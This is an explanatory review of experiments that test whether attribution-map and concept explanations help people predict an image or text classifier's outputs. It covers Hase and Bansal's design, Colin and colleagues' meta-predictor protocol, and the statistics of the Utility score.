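# Do concept explanations help people predict a classifier? Forward simulation and meta-predictor experiments

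## Predicting a model as a test of understanding it

Forward simulation is a task in which someone predicts what a machine-learning model will output for a given input. Researchers use it to test explanations, reasoning that a person who has learned from an explanation how a model works should be able to predict its output on a new input. Simulatability is the accuracy of these predictions, and experimenters usually measure it with and without an explanation.

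The standard example is a classifier (a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes) that labels photographs as "husky" or "wolf". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately trained a bad one on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose. If people must guess its output for a new photograph of a husky in a snowy field, those who have found out about the snow will correctly guess "wolf", while those who know dogs but not the classifier will guess "husky" and be wrong, because the guess has to match the classifier's output and not the animal.

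### Heatmaps and concepts

The usual way to explain an image classifier is an attribution map, a heatmap of the pixels that most influenced one prediction. For the husky in the field, a good map would highlight the snow. A concept explanation instead identifies recurring, recognizable features the model uses, such as "snow" or "pointed ear", and gives the importance of each.

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, illustrate the difference with a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon, which a network trained on the ImageNet photo collection classified as a shovel. An ordinary heatmap marks some influential pixels but doesn't explain what they have to do with shovels. CRAFT, their method for finding concepts in a network's internal activity, produced two, which they interpreted as "dirt" and "ski pants". Dirt is common in pictures of shovels, and people often wear ski pants to clear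 snow from a driveway. For each concept, CRAFT also produced a concept attribution map, a heatmap of where it had detected the concept in the photo.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) say in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that attribution maps show "where" a model looks but not "what" it sees there. In their example, a classifier recognizes animals by their ears, and a heatmap can highlight the ears without showing whether a pointed tip or a broad base made the difference. This gap matters less for the huskies, because anyone who sees the background highlighted can also see that it is snow.

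Neither kind of explanation is guaranteed to be faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model computes. Fel and colleagues warn that the concepts that make sense to people may not be the ones a model relies on. Even a faithful concept explanation might not help people predict the classifier, and only an experiment can settle whether it does.

### Prediction as a definition of understanding

*Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) defines a method as interpretable if a user can predict its results correctly and efficiently. The paper's method summarizes a large set of images by selecting typical examples (prototypes) and atypical ones that the prototypes don't cover (criticisms). In a pilot study, four people assigned new animal photos to one of six groups, such as red fox or kit fox. Their accuracy averaged 87.5% with prototypes and criticisms, 75%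 with prototypes alone and 56% with the full set of raw images. The sample was very small, and the standard deviations ran from 20 to 41 percentage points. The participants were also predicting which group a picture belonged to, not a trained classifier's output.

A year later, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) named the test forward simulation in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They divided evaluations of explanations into three levels. Application-grounded evaluation has experts do their actual work, such as doctors making diagnoses. Human-grounded evaluation simplifies the task so that lay participants can do it. Functionally-grounded evaluation computes a score without human participants. Forward simulation is a human-grounded evaluation in which participants receive an input and an explanation and must give the model's output, "regardless of the true output".

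The person who makes the prediction is now often called a meta-predictor, a predictor of a predictor. The word appears in Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, but there the explanation itself is the meta-predictor. They treat an explanation as a rule Q that predicts how a model f will respond. For a classifier that detects robins, one such rule is that f answers "yes" exactly when the image x shows a robin. The rule's error is

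$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \delta_{Q(x;f)}\right],$$

where δ is 1 if the rule holds for image x and 0 if it does not, so that the error is the expected share of images on which the rule fails. Fong and Vedaldi use this error to measure faithfulness, and they credit the underlying idea of explanations as predictors to a 2015 workshop paper by Turner.

Colin and colleagues applied the term "meta-predictor" to the person who has to learn the rule instead of to the rule itself, which changes what the error means. A person would predict poorly from a list of all of a network's parameters, which is perfectly faithful but incomprehensible, and also from a simple, appealing account that is false. Human prediction accuracy therefore depends on both faithfulness and comprehensibility, and a poor score alone does not show which was missing.

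### Tasks that resemble forward simulation

In counterfactual simulation, participants know the model's output for one input and must reason about a changed version of that input. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version, they say what change would produce a different output. Later experimenters have shown participants an edited input and asked for the new output. In both versions, participants must judge whether an edit changes the output, which they can do without knowing how the model classifies new inputs.

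In other experiments, people judge whether the model is right. According to Colin and colleagues, participants in a 2022 evaluation called HIVE saw four predictions with their explanations and picked the correct one. Someone can do well at that just by recognizing the object. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) studied a model that answers questions about pictures. Participants predicted the model's failures in one task and its actual answers in another, and only the second task is forward simulation.

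People can also try to predict when a single concept or neuron in the network will be active. If they succeed, that is evidence that the description of that concept or neuron is accurate. But a classifier combines many such parts, so a person may know exactly when the "snow" unit fires and still not know which class the classifier will output.

### Hase and Bansal's experiment

In early experiments, explanations did little to help people predict a model. *It Takes Two to Tango* (2017), which studied question answering about images, tentatively concluded that existing explanations did not yet make people's predictions more accurate. Familiarity with such models seemed to help more. On a short test of predicting the model's failures, a specialist in these models scored 80% and a computer vision researcher from outside the specialty scored 60%. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional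 Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) compared groups of online participants and found that heatmaps helped people notice some features an image classifier was sensitive to, but helped very little in predicting its output for new images.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, thought that earlier simulation tests had not isolated the effect of the explanation, and they combined four precautions:

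- They explained one set of examples and tested people on another. This prevents label leakage, in which an explanation gives away the answer without teaching how the model works.
- They compared accuracy after explanations with accuracy after the same examples without explanations.
- They balanced the test items between cases the model got right and cases it got wrong, so that guessing the true label would not pay.
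- They required a prediction for every item, so that an explanation covering only a few cases gained no advantage.

Leakage is a serious problem for some methods. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced alongside the husky classifier, fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour around one input. The version Hase and Bansal displayed included the linear model's own prediction. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) replaced the human participant with a software agent. After 16 training observations, the agent predicted the classifier with 94.2% accuracy when it received LIME explanations that included the linear model's prediction, and with 86.3% accuracy when it received only the feature weights.

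Hase and Bansal tested LIME and four other explanation methods. Anchor gives a rule under which the prediction will very probably stay the same. Decision Boundary lists a series of edits that flips the prediction. Prototype is a separate classifier that displays the stored example most similar to the input, and Composite combines the other four methods. None of the five is a concept explanation. The experiments used text and tabular data, but no images. One neural network classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and another used census-style records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

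The participants were 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics. Some took part in a second condition, for a total of 39 tests and 2,166 responses. In the forward test, they studied 16 examples with the true labels and the model's predictions, then predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs without looking back at the examples. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the model's output for the same new inputs again. The counterfactual test also had a round without explanations and a round with them. The table gives the change in accuracy between rounds, in percentage points, with the half-width of the 95% confidence interval.

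| Explanation | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting accuracy) | 69.71% | 63.13% |
| LIME | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +5.25 ± 10.59 |
| Anchor | +0.86 ± 10.48 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |
| Prototype | −2.64 ± 9.59 | +9.53 ± 8.55 |
| Decision Boundary | −0.92 ± 11.87 | +2.48 ± 11.62 |
| Composite | −2.07 ± 8.51 | +7.36 ± 9.38 |

No method produced a significant gain in forward simulation, and the estimates for three of the five were slightly negative. Prototype helped in the counterfactual test (p = .032). When Hase and Bansal pooled the two tests and split the results by type of data, LIME raised accuracy on the income records by 11.25 points (± 8.83, p = .014), and no method clearly affected accuracy on the film reviews. These gains are weak evidence because each way of grouping the data involves ten comparisons. Even if no explanation had any effect, a threshold of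 .05 would produce an average of one "significant" result for every two groupings. The intervals are also wide enough that the tests could have missed a useful effect, and Hase and Bansal ask readers to treat the results with caution for that reason.

One of their failures suggests how an accurate explanation can be useless for prediction. The model had rated a review beginning "A bittersweet film" as positive, and Anchor gave the single word "bittersweet" as the condition for that rating. When the opening was changed to "A teary film", the model switched to negative. Anchor's rule offered no guidance here because it applies only to sentences containing "bittersweet". Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 responses to this item were correct after explanations.

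Colin and colleagues later raised two objections to the design. Participants saw the true labels while learning, which are irrelevant to the model's predictions and may distract from them. Everyone also saw the examples first without explanations and then with them, so the effect of the explanations can't be separated from the effect of practice. But practice should raise the second score, and the forward scores barely changed. The fixed order therefore casts more doubt on the few gains than on the general lack of them. Their own protocol drops the labels and assigns different people to each condition.

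### Why not simply ask people?

Asking people about a model is easier than testing whether they can predict it, and the husky classifier was first used in a study that took the easier approach. Ribeiro and colleagues showed 27 graduate students ten of the classifier's predictions, two of them wrong, and asked whether they trusted it and how they thought it worked. Before seeing explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted it, and afterwards 3 did. The number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. The loss of trust was plainly an improvement, but the experimenters could tell only because they had built the classifier and knew it did not deserve trust. With an ordinary model, nobody knows in advance how much trust is right, though a person's prediction of its output can always be checked against what it does.

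People may also like an explanation because it agrees with what they already believe. Colin and colleagues cite this confirmation bias as a reason to test prediction, along with much psychology research holding that explanations serve to support learning that carries over to new cases. Hase and Bansal could compare liking with predicting because their participants rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed why the system "thought what it did". Composite was among the best rated on the income records, with a mean of 5.10, and it improved accuracy by 0.33 points. On the film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct counterfactual prediction. That range is consistent with no relationship but does not prove there is none.

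In a more recent study with similar results, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would sort curves into two classes. Highlighted stretches of each curve served as the explanation. Four groups saw highlights that overlapped the decisive stretch by 100, 85, 70 or 55%. Participants' ratings tracked their accuracy only in the group whose explanations were fully correct. People would most want to rely on self-reports when they can't check whether an explanation is correct, as is usually the case with real systems, but self-reports are least dependable then.

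Prediction also has weaknesses as a test. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) warn in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* that both proxy tasks and ratings can mislead. Predicting a classifier's output is a proxy for what a user would actually do with the explanation. A correct prediction doesn't guarantee a correct account of the model either. Some of Baer and colleagues' participants predicted the AI accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked which one it used.

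## How a meta-predictor experiment is run

Colin and colleagues designed their protocol to work with any kind of explanation, but their own study tested only attribution maps. Fel and colleagues later used the same procedure to test concept explanations, and *VisionLogic* (2025), which introduces another concept method, reports a rerun with new participants. Much of the human evidence on concepts therefore depends on the details of this one design.

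### What a participant does

Colin and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where workers do short tasks for pay. They gave priority to workers with the site's "Master" qualification, and otherwise required 10,000 completed tasks and an approval rate above 98%. The experiment took about five to eight minutes and paid $1.40, or $10.50 to $16.80 an hour.

In the experiment on foxes, for example, workers first read a consent form and practiced on a simplified version of the main task. The practice session taught them how to use a heatmap to work out a model's rule and included five test images of cats. They then read in the instructions for the main task that the AI sometimes made mistakes, that it had answered "red fox" half the time and "kit fox" the other half, and that they would have to answer as it would. They took a short quiz to check that they had read this,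 with questions such as whether the AI was always right.

The main experiment had three sessions. In each session, participants studied five images along with the classifier's output for each one and, in most groups, an explanation of that output. They then saw seven new images, without outputs or explanations, and predicted which of the two classes the classifier would choose for each. The five training images stayed available on the same page, in what Colin and colleagues call a reservoir. Over the three sessions, each participant studied 15 images and made predictions for 21 new ones.

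Each test also included a catch trial, an image repeated from that session's training set. The answer was still on the page, so anyone paying attention should have got it right. Colin and colleagues discarded the data of everyone who failed a catch trial, missed a practice image or gave a wrong answer in the quiz.

The analysis included 723 of the 1,150 participants: 242 for the husky classifier, 240 for the leaf classifier and 241 for the fox classifier. The participants for each classifier were divided into eight groups of about 30. Six groups saw heatmaps, each from a different attribution method. The baseline group saw no explanations, and the control group saw heatmaps unrelated to the model. An explanation method's score is its group's prediction accuracy divided by the baseline group's, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped.

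The screening removed 37% of the participants, so the results come from attentive people who had already shown in a practice session that they could learn from a heatmap. This includes the baseline group, because everyone did the practice session before the experimenters split them into groups.

### The three classifiers

Each scenario represents a different reason for wanting an explanation. In Husky vs. Wolf, the reason is to find a bias. Colin and colleagues used InceptionV1, the same network as the original husky study, and biased it with a similar set of photographs so that it classified by background. They therefore knew what a successful participant should discover. They also had reason to expect explanations to help, because the students in *Why Should I Trust You?* had noticed the snow far more often after seeing explanations, so they treated the scenario as a check on the protocol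 itself.

In the leaf scenario, people try to learn a strategy that a machine has found and they could not easily find themselves. The images come from *Computer vision cracks the leaf code*, a 2016 paper by Peter Wilf and colleagues, who trained a system to sort leaves into botanical families. Botanists had "cleared" the leaves, which means they bleached them and then stained them to bring out the veins. Colin and colleagues picked two families, Betulaceae (the birch family) and Celastraceae (the spindle family), that people cannot tell apart by leaf shape, so participants had to notice finer features, such as the veins or the leaf's edge. *VisionLogic* reports that the dataset is no longer available, and its rerun of the experiment used otters and beavers instead.

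The Kit Fox vs. Red Fox task is about understanding a classifier's failures. The classifier is a ResNet50, a standard image network, trained on ImageNet without any deliberate bias. Colin and colleagues chose these two species because the network confuses them often enough to supply plenty of errors. Unlike with the huskies, no one knew in advance which rule participants should find, or whether the errors followed any rule simple enough to learn from 15 pictures. A poor result on the foxes is therefore harder to interpret, since the explanations may have been bad or there may have been little that a person could learn in the time.

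### What each design choice prevents

Participants do not see explanations during the test, because an explanation can reveal the classifier's answer, a problem called label leakage. If a heatmap were red whenever the classifier answered "wolf" and blue whenever it answered "husky", participants who saw it at test could score 100% without noticing the snow. Colin and colleagues make the same point with a hypothetical attribution method that encodes only the prediction. Such leakage does no harm in the learning phase, when participants see the classifier's answer anyway. Without explanations at test, they can use only what they learned from them about how the classifier works.

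With this precaution, the experiment can't detect the benefit of an explanation that helps only while a person is looking at it. Hase and Bansal suspected that their Prototype method produced such explanations, because it helped only in the counterfactual test, where explanations stayed visible.

Leaving out the true labels keeps participants' attention on the classifier's output. This works well for leaves because few online workers can name a leaf's family. But people can label huskies and foxes themselves, so they may name the animal instead of predicting the classifier's output.

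Colin and colleagues chose the husky and fox images so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, which keeps participants from predicting its output just by recognizing the animal. Suppose a test had equal numbers of wolves in snow, wolves on grass, huskies in snow and huskies on grass. A classifier that looks only at the background would call everything in snow a wolf, and would be wrong about the wolves on grass and the huskies in snow. Someone who named every animal correctly would match its output half the time, no better than chance, while someone who had learned the rule about snow would match it every time. The experimenters didn't balance the leaf images this way because they did not expect participants to know any botany.

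Balancing also means that participants don't see the classifier as it normally behaves. The fox test deliberately draws many of its images from cases where the ResNet50 fails, so a good score shows that someone can predict the classifier on this difficult mixture. In ordinary use, where the classifier is right more often, a person might predict it quite well just by naming the animal.

Each person took part in only one condition, which removes the practice effect in Hase and Bansal's design. Separate groups also make it cheap to test a new method later, because researchers can recruit one new group and compare it with the old ones. Colin and colleagues estimate that this costs about $50 per scenario. Fel and colleagues evidently reused the earlier groups, since their baseline and control results are identical to the earlier ones and they list group sizes only for the concept conditions (22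 to 32 people each).

Reusing the original baseline group weakens the comparison. Randomly assigned groups should differ only by chance, but Fel and colleagues recruited their participants in a later round that required 5,000 completed tasks instead of 10,000, so they may have differed from the baseline group in other ways. Using separate groups also makes the results noisier because some people are better at the task. Hase and Bansal removed much of this variation by comparing each person's second score with their first.

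The reservoir reduces how much participants have to remember. Without one, some of Hase and Bansal's participants found it hard to retain what they had learned, so a low score could mean that the explanation was useless or that people had forgotten it. Colin and colleagues' reservoir only partly solves this, because it holds just the five images from the current session to avoid filling the screen. By the third session, participants had to remember the first ten images unaided.

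The table compares the two designs, using Hase and Bansal's forward test.

| | Colin and colleagues | Hase and Bansal |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 723 online workers | 29 of 32 undergraduates, tested in person |
| Training examples | 15, in three batches of five | 16, studied twice |
| True labels while learning | Hidden | Shown |
| Comparison | Between different people | The same people before and after explanations |
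| Looking back during the test | Allowed, for the latest five examples | Not allowed |
| Explanations during the test | Hidden | Hidden |
| Share of test items the model got wrong | Half, for huskies and foxes | Half |

Hase and Bansal balanced their examples slightly more strictly. They included equal numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, and used a screening test to check that participants understood this.

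### The control condition

People who receive an explanation with each image might do better just because they have more to look at and so pay closer attention. To test for this, the control group saw a heatmap with every training image, as the attribution groups did, but theirs was a bottom-up saliency map, which depends only on the image and not on the classifier.

*Multi-scale Discriminant Saliency with Wavelet-based Hidden Markov Tree Modelling* (2013) describes bottom-up saliency as the tendency of some parts of a scene to attract the eye before knowledge or experience has any influence. Colin and colleagues cite work by Itti, whose well-known saliency model relies on contrast between a spot and its surroundings, according to *A Novel Method to Study Bottom-up Visual Saliency and its Neural Mechanism* (2016). A red berry on a green bush would stand out on a saliency map from this model,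 whether or not it affected a classifier's prediction.

The table gives accuracy averaged over the three sessions, and the control group's score.

| Scenario | Baseline group | Control group | Control score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky vs. Wolf | 61.6% | 58.6% | 0.95 |
| Leaves | 75.2% | 76.7% | 1.02 |
| Kit Fox vs. Red Fox | 59.9% | 56.1% | 0.94 |

The control maps did not noticeably improve anyone's predictions, so a large gain from a real explanation is unlikely to come from closer attention alone. Colin and colleagues write that these uninformative maps even reduced people's accuracy, "suggesting that giving a wrong explanation is worse than giving no explanations at all".

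Their data do not establish this. The control group did slightly better than the baseline group on the leaves, 3.0 points worse on the huskies and 3.8 points worse on the foxes. Most of the gap on the foxes came from the last session, when the control group scored 48.5% and the baseline group 58.8%. The control group was ahead in the first session. Colin and colleagues report baseline comparisons for the attribution methods that significantly beat the baseline, but not for the control. They found no significant difference on the foxes in their overall test across all eight groups.

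The groups were also too small to detect differences of this size reliably. *VisionLogic* reports the spread of individual scores in its own baseline and control groups. If the spread in the original study was similar, a 95% confidence interval for the difference between two groups of 30 would extend about 10 points on either side of the estimate for the huskies and 5 to 6 points for the foxes. Both observed deficits are well within those margins.

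The rerun provides a second test. It involved 465 people from Prolific, another recruitment website, after 66 others failed the screening. The control scores were 0.92 on the huskies, 1.00 on the otters and beavers and 0.93 on the foxes. None differed significantly from the baseline after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 1.0, 1.0 and .14).

The correction multiplied each p-value by ten because the study compared ten pairs of groups. Without it, the p-value for the foxes would be about .014, which is some evidence that the control maps lowered participants' scores. But all three groups that saw concept explanations also scored below the baseline on the foxes, so the baseline group may have done unusually well. It is also unclear what the control group saw. *VisionLogic* calls its control a bottom-up saliency map but cites the 2014 paper that introduced Saliency, an attribution method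 that depends on the model. If participants saw those maps, the control explanations contained information about the model.

Even a reliable deficit would not show whether the maps were useless or misleading. In a photo of a husky in the snow, a map of whatever catches the eye might mark the dog and so draw people's attention away from the background that the classifier used. Such a map could hurt their predictions more than a map of random blotches. Colin and colleagues call their control both "non-informative" and "wrong", but an experiment would need two control groups to tell the two effects apart.

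The control has a further gap when researchers use the protocol to test concepts. A concept explanation gives people more to examine than an ordinary heatmap does. It may show a set of image fragments that share a feature, for example. The matching control would be a set of equally recognizable fragments unrelated to the classifier. Neither Fel and colleagues nor *VisionLogic* included such a group, so we can't tell from their control condition how much of a concept method's effect comes from the format.

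### Who and what the protocol leaves out

Colin and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol does not account for expertise in machine learning, and that the best explanation for a novice might not be the best for an expert. The original husky study used graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course, because its task required some familiarity with misleading correlations. An engineer looking for a bias would already suspect the background of a photograph, and might gain less from an explanation that pointed to it. The engineer might also understand a complicated explanation that someone who has spent five minutes on the task cannot follow.

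The protocol also uses only two classes at a time, to keep the task manageable. Colin and colleagues note that any larger problem can be turned into a choice between one class and "other". But a two-class test is much easier than full prediction. The fox network had learned the 1,000 ImageNet categories, and someone who can predict when it will choose "kit fox" over "red fox" may not know when it will call the animal a coyote.

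Finally, participants study the classifier only briefly. In the groups that saw attribution maps, average total times ranged from about 155 to 274 seconds, and speed had no clear relation to how useful the explanation was. That is long enough to learn a rule such as "snow means wolf", but probably too short to learn how a classifier weighs a dozen features against one another, even with an excellent explanation. The *VisionLogic* rerun doubled the number of training images, with 5, 10 and 15 in successive sessions, but still took only about eight to ten minutes. Neither study can show whether people would learn more from explanations over several hours, or whether the baseline group would catch up with that long to study the examples.

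## The Utility score and how precise it is

For a given amount of training, Colin and colleagues write their Utility score, the ratio of an explanation group's accuracy to the baseline group's, as

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\left(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\right)}{P\left(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\right)}$$

f is the classifier, x is a new image and f(x) is the class the classifier outputs for it. ψ(K) is a meta-predictor who studied K training images with the classifier's outputs and explanations, and ψ(K)(x) is that person's guess about the new image. ψ(0) is a meta-predictor who studied the same K images and outputs but saw no explanations, which is what the zero denotes. P is the probability that the guess matches the classifier's output, which the experimenters estimate from the share of correct guesses in the test.

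K was 5, 10 and 15 at the ends of the three sessions. In the husky scenario, one group saw heatmaps from Grad-CAM, an attribution method that highlights fairly large regions of an image. After five training images, this group predicted 77.6% of the classifier's outputs and the baseline group predicted 55.7%, which gives a Utility-5 of 1.39. The two groups predicted 85.7% and 66.2% in the second session, for a Utility-10 of 1.29, and 84.1% and 62.9% in the third, for a Utility-15 of 1.34. The Grad-CAM group improved by 8.1 points between the first two sessions, but its score fell because the baseline group improved by 10.5 points.

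### Combining the sessions

Colin and colleagues define the overall Utility score as the area under the curve of Utility-K plotted against K. Fel and colleagues, who reprint the same scores beside their own, describe a simpler calculation: average a group's accuracy over the three sessions and divide by the baseline group's average. For Grad-CAM on the huskies, this gives

$$\frac{(77.6 + 85.7 + 84.1)/3}{(55.7 + 66.2 + 62.9)/3} = \frac{82.5}{61.6} = 1.34,$$

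which is the published score.

The trapezoid rule, the usual way to calculate an area under a curve, joins neighbouring points with straight lines and measures the area beneath them. It gives Grad-CAM an area of 13.3 between K = 5 and K = 15. A method that made no difference would have an area of 10, so dividing by 10 gives a score of 1.33 on the same scale as the published scores. This is slightly lower than the ratio of averages because the trapezoid rule gives the middle session, where Grad-CAM did worst relative to the baseline, twice the weight of each of the others.

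The other rows show the same pattern. Fel and colleagues' table contains 30 scores, ten for each scenario. The ratio of averages reproduces 27 of them to two decimal places and misses the other three by 0.01. It reproduces nine of the ten husky scores, while the trapezoid rule reproduces one. The published Utility scores are therefore ratios of average accuracies. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), Fel's thesis, nevertheless repeats the area definition next to the unchanged numbers. The two calculations never differ by more than 0.02 on the huskies, so the choice matters little in practice, but anyone adding a new method to the benchmark should use the averages.

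### The ceiling

The highest possible Utility score is 1 divided by the baseline group's accuracy, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. With two equally common classes, random guessing is right half the time, so it scores 0.5 divided by the baseline group's accuracy.

| Scenario | Baseline accuracy | Score for random guessing | Score for perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky vs. Wolf | 61.6% | 0.81 | 1.62 |
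| Leaves | 75.2% | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Kit Fox vs. Red Fox | 59.9% | 0.83 | 1.67 |

Scores from different scenarios are therefore not comparable. The Grad-CAM group got more than one in six husky predictions wrong, yet its score of 1.34 is above the maximum possible score for the leaves. The leaf scores look modest partly because people learned a good deal about that classifier from the examples alone, so explanations could add less.

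### Two alternatives to the ratio

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use two other measures to test the explanations that language models give of their own answers. If a is accuracy with explanations and b is accuracy without them, the first measure is the plain difference, a − b, which they call the simulatability gain. The second is the normalized simulatability gain,

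$$\frac{a - b}{1 - b},$$

which is the share of the baseline group's errors that the explanations removed. It is 1 if people become perfect predictors and 0 if the explanations make no difference. A negative value means that people predicted worse with explanations.

For Grad-CAM on the huskies, the difference is 82.5 − 61.6 = 20.9 points. The baseline group got 38.4% of its predictions wrong, so the explanations removed 20.9/38.4, or 54%, of the errors. The table also includes results for SmoothGrad, which averages heatmaps over slightly altered copies of an image to reduce visual noise.

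| Method and scenario | Utility score | Difference in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, huskies | 1.34 | +20.9 | 54% |
| SmoothGrad, huskies | 1.20 | +12.4 | 32% |
| SmoothGrad, leaves | 1.13 | +9.8 | 40% |

SmoothGrad helped more on the huskies than on the leaves when measured by the Utility score or the plain difference, but more on the leaves when measured by the share of errors removed. Within one scenario, the methods rank in the same order on all three measures because they share a baseline, so the choice of measure affects only comparisons between scenarios.

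The plain difference is the easiest to interpret and to test statistically, but it also has a ceiling, which is 38 points for the huskies and 25 for the leaves. The share of errors removed has the same maximum on every dataset, but it becomes unstable when the baseline is high. Mayne and colleagues point out that its variance grows as the denominator shrinks. If a baseline group were already 95% accurate, a two-point improvement would count as removing 40% of the errors, and two points could easily be noise. Negative scores on this measure also aren't comparable across datasets. Random guessing would score −30% on the huskies and −101% on the leaves.

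Reporting both groups' accuracies is the most informative option, because a reader can calculate any of the three from them. Colin et al. and Fel et al. report both accuracies for every session.

### How much noise to expect

Neither paper gives standard errors for these accuracies, so the ones below are a fresh calculation from the design and the published averages. The standard error is the typical amount by which an estimate would vary if the experimenters repeated the study with new people. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the formulas for tests of language models, and they apply equally well to human answers. For an accuracy p measured on n independent answers,

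$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Thirty people who each make 21 predictions give 630 answers. If 85% are correct, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such groups is 2.0 points, the square root of the sum of the two squared errors.

This assumes that each answer is independent of the others, which is unlikely. A participant who has noticed the snow will get most of the husky images right, and one who is still naming the animals will get about half of them wrong. Thirty people answering 21 questions each therefore provide less information than 630 people answering one question each. If ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same person, and each person gives m answers, the variance grows by a factor of

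$$1 + (m - 1)\rho.$$

With 21 answers and a correlation of only 0.1, the factor is 3, and the standard error of the difference rises from 2.0 to about 3.5 points. Miller found a larger effect on a reading test with several questions per passage, where accounting for the grouping roughly tripled the standard error.

The baseline groups had accuracies below 85%, and the formula gives larger standard errors for accuracies closer to 50%. The standard error of the difference between Grad-CAM and the baseline on the huskies is 2.5 points if answers are independent and 4.3 points if they have a correlation of 0.1.

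The published statistics can be used to check which of these is more realistic. Colin and colleagues compared their eight groups with an analysis of variance, whose result, F, is large when the differences between the groups' averages are large relative to the variation between individuals. They publish both F and the averages, so one can calculate the variation between individuals. Assuming groups of equal size, individual accuracies had a standard deviation of about 14 points on the huskies, 10 on the leaves and 11 on the foxes. The standard error of a difference between two groups is then about 3.7, 2.5 and 2.9 points respectively. These figures imply that the correlation between one person's answers is about 0.05 on the huskies and lower on the leaves and foxes, so 0.1 is somewhat pessimistic. The spread of scores in the *VisionLogic* rerun suggested a larger standard error for the huskies,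 about 5 points, and a similar one for the foxes.

The standard error is 3.7 points, so the 95% confidence interval for Grad-CAM's advantage on the huskies runs from about 14 to 28 points. This corresponds to a Utility score of 1.20 to 1.48, or to removing 40 to 69% of the errors. Grad-CAM clearly helps on these images, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The intervals are also approximate, because each group has hundreds of answers but only about 30 people, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against this kind of calculation with fewer than a few hundred data points.

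Smaller effects are much harder to establish. A single comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors. That is about 10 points of accuracy on the huskies, or a Utility score of 1.17, and about 7 points on the leaves, or 1.09. The experiment could easily miss a modest but useful benefit from an explanation method. It also can't rank methods that perform similarly. Five of the six heatmap methods scored between 1.10 and 1.13 on the leaves, a range of only 2.4 points of accuracy, or about one standard error.

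Colin and colleagues aimed for 30 people per group to have enough statistical power. By contrast, *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) reports that more than 88% of the quantitative user studies it reviewed had no stated justification for their sample size.

### Every score depends on one baseline group

The scores in a scenario are all divided by the same baseline, so an error in the baseline shifts them all together. Suppose a typical husky baseline group would have scored 65% instead of 61.6%. Grad-CAM's score would fall from 1.34 to 1.27 and SmoothGrad's from 1.20 to 1.14, even though neither group's answers had changed. A shift of this size is well within the uncertainty for a group of 30.

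Testing more explanation methods does not reduce this error, because each new method is compared with the same 30 or so people. Several scores above 1 are therefore not independent confirmations that explanations help, since they all depend partly on the same baseline result. The concept methods have the same problem because Fel and colleagues reused the earlier baseline. Comparing two explanation methods avoids it, because dividing one Utility score by the other cancels the baseline and leaves the ratio of the two groups' accuracies. Enlarging the baseline group alone would make every score in the scenario more precise.

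### What can raise the score

An average accuracy of 82.5% doesn't show how many participants learned the classifier's rule. Every participant might have learned something that works on about four images in five. Or 65% of them might have discovered the rule about the background and predicted perfectly, while the other 35% guessed. In the second case, about 23% of the baseline group would have found the rule unaided, and the explanations would have nearly tripled that share. Such a sharp split would produce a standard deviation of nearly 25 points between individuals, well above the 14 estimated from the published results, so it can't fully explain the average. Still, the distribution of individual scores, or participants' own statements of the rule, would be better evidence of what people learned than the average is.

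Closer attention could also raise the score, because the Utility formula doesn't include the control group's result. One way to correct for this is to divide by the control group's accuracy instead of the baseline group's. Grad-CAM's husky score then becomes 1.41, and SmoothGrad's leaf score drops from 1.13 to 1.11. The conclusions for these two methods stay the same, at least if the control maps held people's attention as well as the real ones did.

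The choice of images is a more serious problem, because none of the standard errors above account for it. Each person is tested on 21 images, so one image changes their accuracy by almost five percentage points. If every group sees the same images, an easy one raises every group's accuracy and has little effect on the comparison. But images on which the explanation is unusually helpful can distort it. A heatmap that highlights snow will help a great deal with a husky in a snowy field and perhaps not at all with one on pale gravel, so a test set with many snowy fields would make the method look better than it is.

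Psychologists and neuroscientists know this problem well. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) explains that researchers who want their findings to hold for other pictures or words must treat the ones they used as a sample, just as they treat their participants, because they could have chosen different stimuli. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* notes that most researchers would distrust a brain-imaging study that compared five highly variable people with five others, yet many make essentially the same mistake with their stimuli. Colin and colleagues' analysis of variance treats each person as one observation, which properly handles the correlation between a person's answers, but it doesn't account for the fact that other images could have been chosen.

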